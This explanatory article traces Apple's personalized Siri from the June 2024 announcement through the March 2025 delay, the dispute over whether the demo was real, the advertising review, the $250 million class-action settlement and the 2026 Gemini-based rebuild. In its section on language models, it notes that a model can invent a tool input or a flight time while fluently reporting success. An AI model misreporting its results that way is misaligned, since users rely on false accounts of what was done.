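# Apple's delayed personalized Siri, from WWDC 2024 to the Gemini deal

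## Siri before 2024 and the basic terms

Siri is the voice assistant on Apple's phones, computers, watches and speakers. Dag Kittlaus, Adam Cheyer and Tom Gruber founded a startup called Siri in 2007. Apple bought it, reportedly for more than $200 million, and put the assistant on the iPhone 4S in October 2011. The founders had wanted Siri to be a "do engine" that people would use to get things done, the way they used a search engine to find web pages. Fifteen years later most users still asked it only for simple things such as alarms and music, according to KSL's *They created Siri before Apple bought it*, a CNN article from September 2026.

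In June 2024 Apple announced a far more capable, personalized Siri that would draw on its user's messages, mail and plans and act across apps. Apple postponed it in March 2025, agreed in January 2026 to base its next models on Google's technology, and released a rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, in September 2026. Knowing how the older Siri processed a sentence makes it easier to see why the new version was so hard to build.

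### How the older Siri handled a request

*Active Learning for Domain Classification in a Commercial Spoken Personal Assistant*, a 2019 paper by Apple engineers (Chen, Sagar and colleagues), describes a chain of components that handles a request such as "Set a timer for ten minutes". Each component passes its result to the next.

Before the chain starts, the phone has to detect that someone is addressing it. Apple's *Hey Siri* describes a detector that scores incoming sound against the wake phrase and starts the assistant if the score is high enough. Then:

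1. Speech recognition turns the sound into text.
2. A classifier, which the engineers called the Domain Chooser, assigns the text to one of more than 60 domains. These are subject areas such as Weather, Phone, Music and Payment. A timer would fall under Clock.
3. A parser attaches a label to each word, so that "ten minutes" becomes a duration.
4. Another step combines the domain and the labels into an "intent", a structured command with its blanks filled in: create a timer, length ten minutes.
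5. The Actions component carries out the command.

This works because the request has a single purpose that is on the list, and its words fill every blank. It also takes little grammatical analysis. Holloway's *Voice Assistants (Siri)* gives an example from the original Siri. For "I want to see a thriller", the software matched "thriller" to a film genre and brought up movies, without working out how the verb related to its object.

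Now suppose the cook says, "The pasta went in when Ana texted me, tell me when it's done." The cook still wants a timer, but the Domain Chooser has to pick one domain, and the request could as easily be about messages or cooking as about the clock. Even if it picks Clock, the parser finds no duration to label. The right length depends on how long pasta takes and when Ana's message arrived, and the sentence contains neither. Setting the timer would require looking up both and subtracting the time since the message from the cooking time, and the chain that Chen and colleagues describe has no step for planning that. Apple could have written a special rule for pasta, but it could not have written rules for every way people talk.

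The errors in the 2019 paper are humbler than this. One is "Spell volume", which resembles both "Increase volume", a Settings request, and "Spell climate", a Dictionary request. Others come from the edge of what Siri could do at all: "Pair my Bluetooth" was a Settings request, while "Turn my phone off" was an unsupported function. The Domain Chooser had no category for "none of these", so other components had to catch the requests that belonged nowhere. There were plenty. When the team picked out requests on which the classifier was least certain, human annotators judged 44 percent of them out of domain, meaning that Siri could not deal with them even in principle or that the user's intent was unclear. (That sample was difficult by design, so the figure is no guide to everyday use.)

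Some of the unclear requests, such as "Can you forget that private with 10%", cited by Chen and colleagues, probably began as mishearings. *Modeling Spoken Information Queries for Virtual Assistants* (2023) warns that a sorting method that works on typed text may not carry over directly to speech, because the transcript already contains recognition errors. In a chain of steps like Siri's, a mistake at the first step causes errors in the later ones.

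The Domain Chooser combined seven neural networks and was trained on about 870,000 example requests, some from usage logs and some written by engineers. People had to label new examples by hand, which the paper calls slow and expensive. Replacing 20,000 of the old examples with well-chosen new ones cut the error rate by about 9 percent in relative terms. That is a worthwhile gain for 20,000 labels, but it only improved how Siri sorted requests into existing domains and did not add new capabilities.

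John Burkey, whom Apple assigned to improve Siri in 2014, gave a harsher account in Firstpost's *AI Race* (2023), a reprinted New York Times report. He said that adding a few phrases could require rebuilding Siri's whole database, which took up to six weeks, and that adding a more complex feature could take nearly a year. Burkey worked on Siri for only two years, so his account describes the mid-2010s, and Apple may have fixed some of these problems since.

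### What a large language model does differently

The same New York Times report calls Siri and its rivals "command-and-control systems", which handle a finite list of requests. A large language model has no such list. It is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict, piece by piece, how a text continues. To predict well, the network must learn a lot about how people phrase things and what they usually mean, so nobody has to label individual sentences in advance.

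The model also takes the earlier part of a conversation as input. If someone asks for the weather in San Francisco and then says "What about New York?", the input for the second answer still includes the first question. The Star's *Apple will revamp Siri to catch up to its chatbot competitors* (2024), another reprinted New York Times report, uses this example and adds that Siri "had never been able to follow a conversation". This slightly overstates a real weakness, since Apple had added some support for follow-up questions in 2017. In Tom's Guide's *Why Siri never worked like ChatGPT*, former Siri researcher Nikola Mrkšić traced the weakness to the assistant's origins in a different era of AI.

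By itself, though, a language model only produces text, so it can write "I have set your timer" without setting one. To act, it needs *tool calling*, in which the software gives the model a list of functions with descriptions, the model picks one and fills in its inputs, and ordinary code runs it. In the pasta example, a capable model might call a message search, then supply a cooking time, then call the timer with the difference. On Apple's devices, many of these functions come from apps, which use a framework called App Intents to declare the actions and content that Siri may use.

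A language model's errors can be harder to notice than those of the old chain, which mostly failed by refusing or by doing something visibly silly. The model can choose the wrong function or invent an input, and still produce a fluent message saying the request succeeded.

*Parameters are* the numbers inside a model that training adjusts and that determine its output. Their count is a rough measure of the model's size. It also limits which devices can run the model, because a device has to hold the parameters in memory. Three billion parameters at two bytes each take up six gigabytes, a large part of a phone's memory, and engineers can compress them only so far before quality suffers. The Star reported that Apple was adding memory to its 2024 iPhones to make room for a model's parameters.

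An *on-device model* runs on the user's phone or computer. It works without a connection and personal data stays on the device, but the model has to be small, and smaller models tend to make more mistakes. A *server model* runs in a data centre and can be many times larger. Apple decided to use both, so it had to send some very personal requests to a server.

### Private Cloud Compute

In iMessage, Apple's messaging service, only the sender and recipient hold the encryption keys, so Apple's servers relay messages they cannot read. This does not work for a language model, which needs a request in readable form to answer it. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but the security firm Trail of Bits judged in *PCC* (2024) that they do not yet scale to models of this size.

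Private Cloud Compute is Apple's system for running AI requests on servers without storing them or letting anyone, including Apple, read them. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the system handles a request. The user's device first checks cryptographic certificates from a small group of servers to confirm that they run software listed in a public log. It then encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address. One of the servers decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

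Apple also left out some standard data-centre tools. Its staff cannot log in to these servers remotely, even during an outage, and the servers keep no general-purpose logs. The system is designed so that an attacker cannot single out one person's requests without breaking into it broadly. Apple promised to publish the software of every production version, so that outside researchers can inspect it and devices can refuse to send requests to servers running anything else.

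Trail of Bits called the design "exceptional", though the title of its piece also warns of flaws. At first the system ran only on Apple's own chips. In June 2026 Apple extended it to Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, as Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes.

### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, in late November 2022. Early in 2023, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, and its AI chief, John Giannandrea, spent weeks testing it. They concluded that Siri needed what The Star's report calls a "brain transplant". Apple then made generative AI a "tent pole" project, its internal term for the few projects it organises the company around, and later cancelled its self-driving car and moved hundreds of engineers to AI. It did so partly because executives worried that AI agents able to order a taxi or make an appointment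 would undercut the App Store, and even that an iPhone without good AI would become a "dumb brick".

Nearly all of this comes from people the New York Times did not name, and Apple declined to comment. Still, the dates fit the newspaper's March 2023 report, which described an internal AI summit at Apple that February and engineers, some from the Siri team, testing language-generating ideas every week.

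### Timeline

- **10 June 2024.** At WWDC, its yearly Worldwide Developers Conference, Apple announces the personalized Siri as part of Apple Intelligence, its new brand for generative AI features.
- **March 2025.** Apple postpones the personalized Siri and puts a new executive in charge of it.
- **June 2025.** Apple executives explain that the first version, which added language-model abilities to the existing Siri, was not reliable enough, and that a rebuilt version will replace it.
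- **1 December 2025.** Apple (2025) announces that Giannandrea is stepping down and will retire in the spring. Amar Subramanya joins as vice president of AI and reports to Federighi.
- **January 2026.** Apple and Google announce that Apple will base its next models on Gemini, Google's family of AI models.
- **8 June 2026.** Apple (2026) unveils Siri AI and opens it to developers for testing.
- **14 September 2026.** Apple (2026) begins the public release with iOS 27, as a beta in English.
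- **26 October 2026.** Apple makes Siri AI available in more languages.

From the first announcement to the public beta took two years and three months.

### How far to trust the evidence

Apple's announcements are reliable on dates, features and job titles, where a false statement would be easy to expose, but they give little information about causes. Apple said the 2025 delay happened because it needed more time to deliver the features, which explains little. Apple also chooses what to leave out. Its press release for Siri AI describes an assistant "rebuilt from the ground up" and does not mention Google, although Apple's security engineers wrote that same month that the company had used the technologies behind Gemini to build the new models.

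Technical documents deserve more trust on how a system works. Chen and colleagues had no reason to overstate the Domain Chooser's accuracy, since they needed its errors to show that their method reduced them. But outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because the data is private, and a 2019 paper about one component is weak evidence about the whole assistant in 2024. Claims about Private Cloud Compute are easier to check because researchers can examine the software itself.

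The delay also led to lawsuits. A complaint contains only one side's allegations and doesn't prove them. Sworn testimony and internal documents are much stronger evidence, but many cases settle before producing any, and a settlement usually leaves the facts undecided.

Most of what outsiders know about events inside Apple comes from the press. Reporters usually know who their unnamed sources are, and good reporters look for a second source, but readers can't check who the sources are or whether there was more than one. Readers can at least avoid counting one report several times. Fortune's *Why Apple made changes to Siri leadership* (2025) reported that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had lost confidence in Giannandrea's ability to deliver products, but it was passing on a Bloomberg report, so it isn't additional evidence for the claim.

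Some anonymously sourced reporting has since proved accurate. In May 2024 the New York Times reported that Apple would show an improved Siri on 10 June and had discussed licensing models from Google, Cohere and OpenAI. Apple announced the new Siri that day, along with a ChatGPT integration, and the Google deal followed in 2026. The newspaper's sources evidently knew Apple's plans. Anonymous explanations of a failure are harder to trust, because the people who know most about it often worked on the project and have a reason to blame another team.

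## What Apple promised in June 2024

Apple Intelligence was the last big item in the WWDC keynote on 10 June 2024. Most of what Apple showed had little to do with Siri, including tools for rewriting text, summaries of mail and notifications, and custom emoji. Kelsey Peterson presented the Siri part, starting with improvements that would come in the first release. While asking about the weather at Muir Beach, Peterson said "Oh, wait, I meant Muir Woods!" and Siri gave the forecast for the woods. Peterson then asked for a calendar event for a hike "there", and Siri correctly interpreted "there" as Muir Woods.

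Apple then presented three abilities it had not finished: personal context, onscreen awareness, and actions within and across apps. Together they make up the personalized Siri.

### The three abilities

*Personal context* meant Siri could use information from the user's own messages, mail, photos, files and calendar. In its press release that day, Apple (2024) gave the example "Play that podcast that Jamie recommended". Siri would find the episode without the user having to remember whether Jamie had mentioned it in a text or an email. Peterson gave a more ambitious example, in which Siri would find a photo of the user's driver's licence, read the number off it and type it into a form the user was filling in.

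With *onscreen awareness*, Siri could act on whatever the user was looking at. If a friend texted a new address, the user could say "Add this address to his contact card" without copying anything or opening another app. Siri would need information from the screen to identify what "this" and "his" referred to.

The promise about *actions* was the broadest. Apple said Siri would take "hundreds of new actions in and across Apple and third-party apps". In one of Peterson's examples, the user asks for photos of Stacey in New York in a pink coat, then says "Make this photo pop" to have Siri enhance one of them. The user then says "Add this to my note with Stacey's bio", and Siri moves the picture from Photos to Notes.

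Craig Federighi gave an example in which a meeting is moved to late afternoon and he wants to know whether he can still get to his daughter's play. To answer, the software would have to identify his daughter, find the details she sent about the play several days earlier, check the meeting's time and place, and predict the traffic between his office and the theatre.

Apple gave a loose timetable. Peterson said the first group of improvements would be available from the start, and that "over the course of the next year, we will be rolling out more features". Taken literally, that means by about June 2025. The press release was vaguer. In it, Apple promised a beta of Apple Intelligence in US English that autumn, with "some features" to follow over the next year, but did not specify which. The main text mostly used the future tense for the three abilities, but one picture caption read "Siri can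 now take hundreds of new actions in and across apps". Someone who skimmed the pictures could easily have thought that Apple had finished these abilities.

### The parts Apple needed

Apple's *Platforms State of the Union*, a more technical developer presentation given the same day, describes the main parts and how they fit together.

Apple planned for Siri to find personal information using a *semantic index*, which is stored on the device and finds content by meaning as well as by exact words. Searching by meaning helps because people rarely remember the exact words of an old message. In *Bring your app to Siri* (2024), another Apple developer talk, the Siri engineer Daniel Niemeyer said that a search for pets would also find cats, dogs and "maybe even snakes".

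The index also reduces how much text the language model has to process. Apple (2024) reported that its on-device model took about 0.6 milliseconds per input token (a word or piece of a word) on an iPhone 15 Pro. At that speed, a thousand tokens of relevant messages take 0.6 seconds, while a million tokens of old mail would take ten minutes, even if the model could accept that much text at once. So the index has to select a few items first, and the model can't use a relevant item that the index misses.

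For actions, Apple relied on its App Intents framework, which was already two years old. What Apple added in 2024 was a set of fixed templates called schemas. The schema for creating a photo album, for example, specifies what inputs the action takes and what it returns. Apple trained its models on these schemas, so they did not have to learn the details of every app. When a user asks for a new album, the following happens:

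1. The model picks the schema for creating an album.
2. The system looks in a "toolbox", which holds the actions that all the installed apps have declared, grouped by schema.
3. It runs the matching action, using the app's own code, and presents the result.

A developer with a photo app therefore benefits from Apple's language models without training anything, but only for actions that have a schema. Apple planned schemas for over 100 actions in twelve domains, such as Books, Camera and Spreadsheets, but developers could try only Mail and Photos in June. The "hundreds" in the keynote may include other actions, such as choosing items from an app's menus, which Siri was supposed to handle without extra work by the developer. The older Siri also had a list of domains, but it needed hand-labelled examples of how people phrase their requests. In the new design, Apple still had to list the actions,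 but it could rely on the language model to interpret much of the phrasing.

Developers could not yet test any of this with Siri itself. Niemeyer demonstrated the new actions in Shortcuts, Apple's app for building automations, by tapping a button and entering the search term himself. This tested whether the app's action worked, but not whether Siri would choose that action or fill in the right search term.

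Onscreen awareness also required a way to get the contents of the screen into the model. Apple said Siri would be able to read the text in any app that used Apple's standard text components. Someone looking at a reminder to wish Grandpa a happy birthday could then say "FaceTime him". *ReALM* (2024), an Apple research paper from that March, describes one way to give a model the screen's contents. The software writes out the items on the screen as text, keeping their rough positions, and a language model works out which one the user means. The method performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4 with far fewer parameters. However, it could fail on requests that depended on exact positions, and it did not cover pictures or other graphics. This was research, so Siri may have used a different method.

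Some component also has to select the actions and put them in order. Apple called this *orchestration* and explained less about it than about the other parts. "Open this photo" needs a single action. The driver's licence request needs at least three, each depending on the one before: find the photo, read the number, and enter it in the right box. If the photo shows an expired licence, the component should ideally detect this before it fills in the form.

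The on-device model had about 3 billion parameters. Apple specialised it for different tasks with adapters, small sets of extra parameters that the device can swap in and out. A larger model ran on Private Cloud Compute. Apple Intelligence was meant to determine whether the device could handle a request and, if not, send only the relevant data to the server. That is hard to predict because even a short question can require a lot of computation.

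### "When is my mom's flight landing?"

Peterson's last demonstration combined most of these parts. Planning to pick up a parent at the airport, Peterson asked: "Siri, when is my mom's flight landing?" Siri took the flight details from an email, checked them against live flight tracking and gave an up-to-date arrival time. (Whether the demonstration used working software later became a matter of dispute.)

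Apple did not publish the internal sequence for this request, but the parts it described suggest roughly these steps:

1. **Identify the person.** The user's contacts may list someone as their mother, but many people never fill that in. In a family's messages, "Mom" can also be the user's wife. If Siri picks the wrong person, every later step can work perfectly and the answer will still be wrong.
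2. **Plan the request.** Siri has to recognise that it needs a private search followed by a public lookup, and decide whether the on-device model can cope. It might mistake the question for a general one and search the web.
3. **Search mail and messages.** The email may say only "I get in Thursday, details below", without the word "flight". The search could miss it or turn up last year's trip. It could also find the original booking and overlook a later message about a change.
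4. **Extract the flight.** A confirmation for a return trip with a connection each way lists four flights, and only one of them lands where the user will be waiting. Siri also has to turn "Thursday" into a date, counting from the day the email was written.
5. **Fetch live data.** Airlines use the same flight number again and again, often every day. With the right number and the wrong date, the tracking service will return a real arrival time for the wrong flight. The service may also be unavailable.
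6. **Answer.** Siri should give the time in the airport's time zone and admit it if an earlier step found nothing. A language model can instead make up a plausible time, and the user may not find out until they get to the airport.

Peterson then asked, "What's our lunch plan?", and Siri found a restaurant reservation in a message from Peterson's mother. The third question, "How long will it take us to get there from the airport?", is harder than it sounds because "there" refers to the restaurant in the second answer and "the airport" refers to the flight's destination in the first. If either answer were wrong, Siri would calculate the travel time to or from the wrong place.

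Two months later, Apple researchers published *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), a test of this kind of work. They reported that even the best models of the time struggled with three kinds of task. In some, one tool would work only after another had changed something. Others required the model to convert everyday wording into the exact form a tool expected, as with "Thursday" above. The rest lacked information the model needed, as in a request about a flight whose number Mom never sent. So Apple's researchers knew by August 2024 that the difficulty was not confined to Apple's models. The results don't show how often the personalized Siri itself failed.

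### The ChatGPT hand-off

Apple also announced that Siri could pass some questions to ChatGPT, and this feature did arrive, in December 2024. Federighi's example was a request for menu ideas using freshly caught fish and vegetables from the garden. When Siri detects a question that ChatGPT might help with, it asks the user for permission to share it, then sends it to OpenAI and presents the answer. The user can include a photo or document, such as a picture of a deck when asking which plants would suit it. Writing Tools, Apple's text-editing features, could also use ChatGPT to write something from scratch.

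Users did not need a ChatGPT account. Apple (2024) said that OpenAI would not store requests from people without an account or use those requests to train models, and that the system would hide these users' IP addresses. OpenAI's data policies applied to anyone who connected an account. Apple also said at the keynote that it intended to add other companies' models later.

The hand-off to ChatGPT was much easier to build than the personalized Siri. Siri only had to recognise a suitable question and pass it on, and ChatGPT could already answer it. But the hand-off could not replace the missing abilities. ChatGPT received only the question and whatever the user agreed to share, and "When is my mom's flight landing?" contains no information about the flight.

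One part of the ChatGPT integration resembled onscreen awareness. A user could ask "What's in this photo?", and Siri would take a screenshot and send it to ChatGPT, which described the image. MacRumors' *Apple Preparing for Upcoming Siri Onscreen Awareness Feature* (2024) noted that ChatGPT could describe a screenshot containing an address, but Siri still could not add that address to a contact card.

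### What arrived and what did not

Apple released its new features in stages, starting with iOS 18.1 on 28 October 2024 (Apple, 2024), followed by iOS 18.2 on 11 December and iOS 18.4 on 31 March 2025 (Apple, 2025). The table covers the main features from the June announcement.

| Promised in June 2024 | Released by 31 March 2025? |
|---|---|
| Writing Tools for rewriting, proofreading and summarising | Yes, iOS 18.1 |
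| Summaries of mail, notifications and recorded calls | Yes, iOS 18.1 |
| Photo search in everyday language, and removal of unwanted objects | Yes, iOS 18.1 |
| Siri's new look, typed requests, better follow-up questions and help with Apple products | Yes, iOS 18.1 |
| Image Playground and Genmoji, for making pictures and emoji | Yes, iOS 18.2 |
| ChatGPT in Siri and Writing Tools | Yes, iOS 18.2 |
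| Priority Notifications, which puts urgent notifications first | Yes, iOS 18.4 |
| Sketch style in Image Playground | Yes, iOS 18.4 |
| Siri: personal context | **No** |
| Siri: onscreen awareness | **No** |
| Siri: new actions within and across apps | **No** |

Apple also extended the released features to more languages and, with iOS 18.4, to iPhones and iPads in the European Union. Most of what Apple had announced arrived within ten months, but the three missing abilities were a bigger part of the announcement than their number suggests. The features that shipped mostly work on material the user has already selected, such as a paragraph or a photo, or do one narrow job such as summarising an email. The missing abilities required Siri to find the right material itself and then act on it, often in several steps.

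Apple kept promising the personalized Siri features in similar words. On 9 September, the day it introduced the iPhone 16, Apple (2024) listed them among features due "later this year and in the months following". In October and December it said they would come "in the months to come". Thurrott's *Apple Confirms April Rollout for New Apple Intelligence Features, Language Support* quoted a February 2025 notice in which Apple still promised "more capabilities for Siri" in "the coming months". Thurrott took this as implicit confirmation of rumours that the work was taking longer than Apple had expected. These statements were all consistent with the June timetable, but none gave a date.

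Meanwhile, Apple gave developers tools for features that users did not have. Matthew Cassinelli's *New developer APIs hint at ‘Personal Context’ for Apple Intelligence* describes additions to the test version of iOS 18.4 that let an app indicate to Siri which item was on the screen. At least some of this groundwork lasted, and in a 2026 developer session Apple again presented App Intents as the way for Siri to find an app's content, take actions in it and understand what is on the screen.

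iOS 18.4 itself was a substantial update. The release notes in MacRumors' *Apple Releases iOS 18.4 With Priority Notifications, Ambient Music, New Emoji* (2025) include recipes in Apple News+, ten more system languages and support for robot vacuum cleaners, but none of the three Siri abilities. By then Apple had already postponed them.

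## The delay of March 2025, the advertising and the lawsuits

In June 2024, Apple told the public to expect the personalized Siri within about a year. Craig Federighi said in Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview*, recorded in June 2025, that Apple had internally expected to release the features by December 2024 or, failing that, by the spring. Apple had not made the December target public when it missed it.

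In February 2025 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that Apple was still racing to finish the software. Pixel Envy's *Apple Confirms Delayed Launch of Personalized Siri Features* quotes a passage saying that some features planned for April might slip to May "or later". April fits iOS 18.4, the original target according to Bloomberg's reporting as summarised in 9to5Mac's *Apple officially delays its ‘more personalized’ version of Siri*. Axios' *Apple confirms delay for AI-enhanced Siri* mentions a more pessimistic Bloomberg report that problems with the overhaul could delay it by years. That report came closer, as Apple released the new Siri 17 months after April 2025.

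### The statement of 7 March

Apple confirmed the delay on Friday 7 March 2025. A spokesperson, Jacqueline Roy, sent a short statement to a few outlets, including Reuters, Axios and Daring Fireball, the blog of the longtime Apple commentator John Gruber. Apple published nothing on its own website. The full statement is in Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features*.

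Roy began with improvements Apple had already made, such as typed requests and the ChatGPT hand-off. Roy then wrote that the features for "a more personalized Siri" would take "longer than we thought" and that Apple anticipated rolling them out "in the coming year".

This committed Apple to very little. "Anticipate" introduces a forecast, and Roy gave no reason for the delay. Roy also named only two of the three missing abilities, leaving out onscreen awareness. And "the coming year" could mean at least three things:

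- the twelve months after the statement, ending in March 2026;
- Apple's next product year, which would run from WWDC in June 2025 to WWDC in June 2026;
- the calendar year 2026.

Gruber argued that Apple meant the product year. He reasoned that if Apple had been able to finish the features for iOS 18.5 or 18.6, it would have kept its original promise and had no delay to announce. He told readers they could "bank on" a release in the next major system, which Apple later named iOS 26. In June 2025 Apple confirmed to Tom's Guide that it meant 2026, and Federighi declined to give a date until the software was ready for people to try. Apple began the public release in September 2026 with iOS 27, within the calendar year but one major version later than Gruber had predicted.

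At first, Gruber was glad that Apple was setting expectations accurately, and he thought a late release was much better than an unreliable one. Five days later, he was far more critical.

### Was the demonstration real?

On 12 March Gruber published the essay "Something Is Rotten in the State of Cupertino", which MacRumors covered the same day in *John Gruber Says 'Something is Rotten' at Apple* (2025). He argued that Apple had shown the personalized Siri only in a *concept video*, a film of how a product might work, rather than demonstrating a working product.

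Gruber's best evidence was what he had seen himself. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Rotten in Cupertino*, he recalled that Apple staff had demonstrated several Apple Intelligence features live to journalists, who could not try them. The personalized Siri features were not among them. In another passage, quoted by 9to5Mac, he wrote that Apple would not or could not show the Siri features even with its own staff following a script on prepared devices. Gruber added that the delay gave Apple an obvious occasion to show a few writers what worked so far, but Apple did not do so.

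Gruber thought Apple's record made this worse. disassociated's *Apple Intelligence, merely smoke and mirrors?* (2025) quotes his claim that Apple had demonstrated only working products for a quarter of a century, so viewers had good reason to take the film at face value. He could forgive lateness, but in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that the "fiasco" was that Apple "pitched a story that wasn't true", and that some people at Apple surely knew it.

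Apple's executives responded in June 2025. In *Apple Execs on What Went Wrong With Siri, iOS 26 and More*, an interview for the Wall Street Journal, Stern (2025) suggested to Federighi that the features had not been "just vaporware". He agreed, and said that Apple had filmed "real working software with a real large language model". Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, denied that it was "demoware only". Federighi conceded that the software became unreliable once a request went "off the beaten path", and said this was why Apple moved to a different design.

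These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Gruber is a reliable source on what Apple showed the press, and Federighi's answer about filming does not contradict him. But Gruber could not see what Apple had internally, and a company can have a prototype that it prefers not to show. Federighi and Joswiak were in a position to know, and they spoke on the record while a lawsuit over the features was under way. They also had strong reasons to defend Apple, and they provided no raw footage or test results to support their answer. "Working software" could describe a system that answered the flight question every time or one that succeeded only after many attempts.

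Gruber's remark about the script is the hardest part for Apple to answer. A scripted demonstration uses only requests chosen in advance. If the prototype could handle the flight question dependably, Apple could have shown it live to a small room of journalists, as it did with other features. Either the software was unreliable even on requests Apple had chosen, or Apple decided that the risk of an embarrassing failure was too great. Most likely, Apple had a prototype that worked at least some of the time and filmed it working. The only direct evidence of how close to release it seemed is Federighi's statement to Tom's Guide that Apple had "high confidence" at the time.

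### How Apple advertised it

Apple announced the features to developers and also used them to sell the iPhone 16, most visibly in a commercial called "More Personal Siri" with the British actor Bella Ramsey. PhoneArena's *This is how much eligible U.S. iPhone users might receive* describes Ramsey seeing someone wave at a business event. An assistant with access to its user's past meetings would be useful in such a situation.

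Joswiak told Stern that Apple ran "one round" of the commercial in October 2024, when it still planned to deliver the feature by the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reported that the Siri ads had been running for several months when Apple pulled them in March 2025. If Fortune is right, Joswiak's explanation covers only part of that period. By January, when people were still buying phones, Apple knew it had missed its December date.

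Federighi argued that the undelivered features were a small part of the keynote. By his count, Apple spent about eight of the keynote's 100 minutes on Siri, and four of those, or 4 percent of the keynote, on features it failed to deliver. Those four minutes were still half of what Apple said about Siri, and the Ramsey commercial showed only undelivered features.

The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body that reviews American advertising, had meanwhile begun its own inquiry. It was mainly concerned with the heading "Available Now" at the top of the Apple Intelligence page on Apple's website, above descriptions of features that Apple released in stages. According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025), published on 22 April, the reviewers found that a reader would reasonably take the heading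 to mean that all the listed features came with the new phones. Apple had explained the staggered release in footnotes, but the reviewers judged them neither clear enough nor close enough to the claim.

These findings concern features that Apple released, such as Genmoji, Priority Notifications and the ChatGPT hand-off. The personalized Siri also appeared under "Available Now", but during the inquiry Apple told the reviewers that the Siri features would be late, changed its promotional material and permanently withdrew the "More Personal Siri" video. The reviewers therefore closed that part of the inquiry without examining the claims or making a finding. For compliance purposes, they treated the claims as if they had recommended that Apple drop them.

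Apple said it disagreed with the findings about features that users now had, but would follow the recommendations. It had already acted on the main one by removing the "Available Now" label from its Apple Intelligence page in late March. Thurrott's *Apple Removes ‘Available Now’ Label From its Apple Intelligence Page* cites The Verge, which dated the change using archived copies of the page.

### Landsheft v. Apple

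Peter Landsheft sued Apple in federal court in northern California on 19 March 2025, twelve days after the delay statement. He proposed a class action, a single case on behalf of everyone in the same position. Seven similar suits followed, and the court combined them. Clarkson Law Firm's *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), which both sides agreed to, gives the history of the litigation. By July 2025 the buyers were relying on the consumer-protection laws of California and more than thirty other states, as well as on older grounds such as fraud and breach of contract.

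The buyers argued that Apple's advertising misled people into paying more for their iPhones than they otherwise would have, according to the Reuters story *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (The Daily Record, 2026). Under this *price premium* theory, even a buyer who likes the phone and would never return it has lost money.

In September 2025, Apple asked the court to dismiss the whole case. It argued in part that the buyers had not properly alleged that they relied on any particular misleading statement when they bought their phones. According to Market Realist's *Apple's $250M Payout Explained* (2026), Apple also argued that its marketing was not misleading because it had delivered nearly two dozen Apple Intelligence features, with only two missing by its count.

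The argument from numbers is weaker than it looks, because counting features gives a custom emoji maker the same weight as an assistant that can search years of mail. The buyers' case depended on which features people thought they were paying for. The count of two missing features also needs explaining, since three Siri abilities were missing. The reliance argument was probably more dangerous for the buyers, because Apple had spread its promises over a keynote, a website and several advertisements, and millions of customers cannot all have seen the same ones.

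The court never decided the question. The parties reached an agreement in principle at mediation on 8 December 2025, five days after Apple filed its last brief on the motion. They made the terms public on 5 May 2026. Apple would pay $250 million to people in the United States who had bought any iPhone 16 model, an iPhone 15 Pro or an iPhone 15 Pro Max between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. Apple admitted no wrongdoing and said in a statement that it was resolving claims about "the availability of two additional features" (quoted in Lake, 2026, *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*).

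Between the agreement in principle and the final terms, the buyers' lawyers obtained tens of thousands of pages of technical, marketing and internal documents, as well as sworn testimony from Apple staff, according to Clarkson Law Firm's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). This evidence is relevant to the dispute over the demonstration. The buyers had alleged that Apple advertised features that did not yet exist, but in the settlement their lawyers signed a statement that the evidence had confirmed "the existence, development, and marketing" of the features at issue.

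That is only weak support for Federighi against the claim that the features in the film didn't exist, because the sentence gives no date for when they existed and no measure of how well they worked. Apple's lawyers also helped word it, and the agreement bars both sides from suggesting that anyone has proved anything about Apple's conduct.

### What a buyer can expect

The $250 million settlement covers about 37 million phones, an average of about $6.76 per phone. However, the agreement sets a standard payment of $25, with a maximum of $95.

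The difference comes from how class actions work. Only people who file a claim share the money, and most eligible buyers usually never do. Apple doesn't get the unclaimed part back, so each claimant's share grows as the number of claims falls. Some of the fund never reaches buyers at all. Mealey's' *Judge Grants Preliminary OK To $250M Settlement For Apple’s Misleading AI Claims* (2026) gives an estimate of $70 million for lawyers' fees, and the costs of running the settlement come out as well. If about $175 million remains, the payments work out roughly like this:

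| Phones claimed | Share of eligible phones | Payment per phone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million | 5% | $95 (the maximum) |
| 2.9 million | 8% | $60 |
| 7 million | 19% | $25 |
| 37 million | 100% | $4.73 |

Lake reports a calculation by the newsletter TidBITS that matches the figures for $95 and $25. In November 2026 the buyers' lawyers told the court that, judging by early claims, people would probably receive at least $61.06 per phone. The lawyers made this forecast in a motion asking for their own fees, so they had an interest in a high number.

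The plaintiffs' experts estimated that each buyer paid $61.06 extra because of the Siri advertising. Across all 37 million phones, that is about $2.26 billion, so Apple is paying roughly 11 percent of the alleged overcharge. A claimant may receive the full $61.06 only because so many other buyers receive nothing. The estimate is based on the plaintiffs' surveys, and the case ended before Apple could challenge it at trial.

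Five of the named buyers opposed the deal, arguing that class members' claims differed greatly in value and that the court should consider dividing the buyers into groups. Judge Noël Wise of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in the *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* of 17 July 2026. Wise held that the Siri features were worth the same on every eligible phone and that the objectors had not raised the point in their own complaint. Wise also wrote that the order decided nothing about the merits of the case.

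The approval is still preliminary. Buyers have until 21 December 2026 to file a claim, object or opt out. PhoneArena's *You might receive your share of Apple's $250M settlement earlier than expected* reported that Wise first set the final hearing for September 2027 and then moved it up to 24 February 2027. If Wise approves the deal, payments go out 60 days after the settlement takes legal effect, and an appeal would delay them.

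### The shareholder suit

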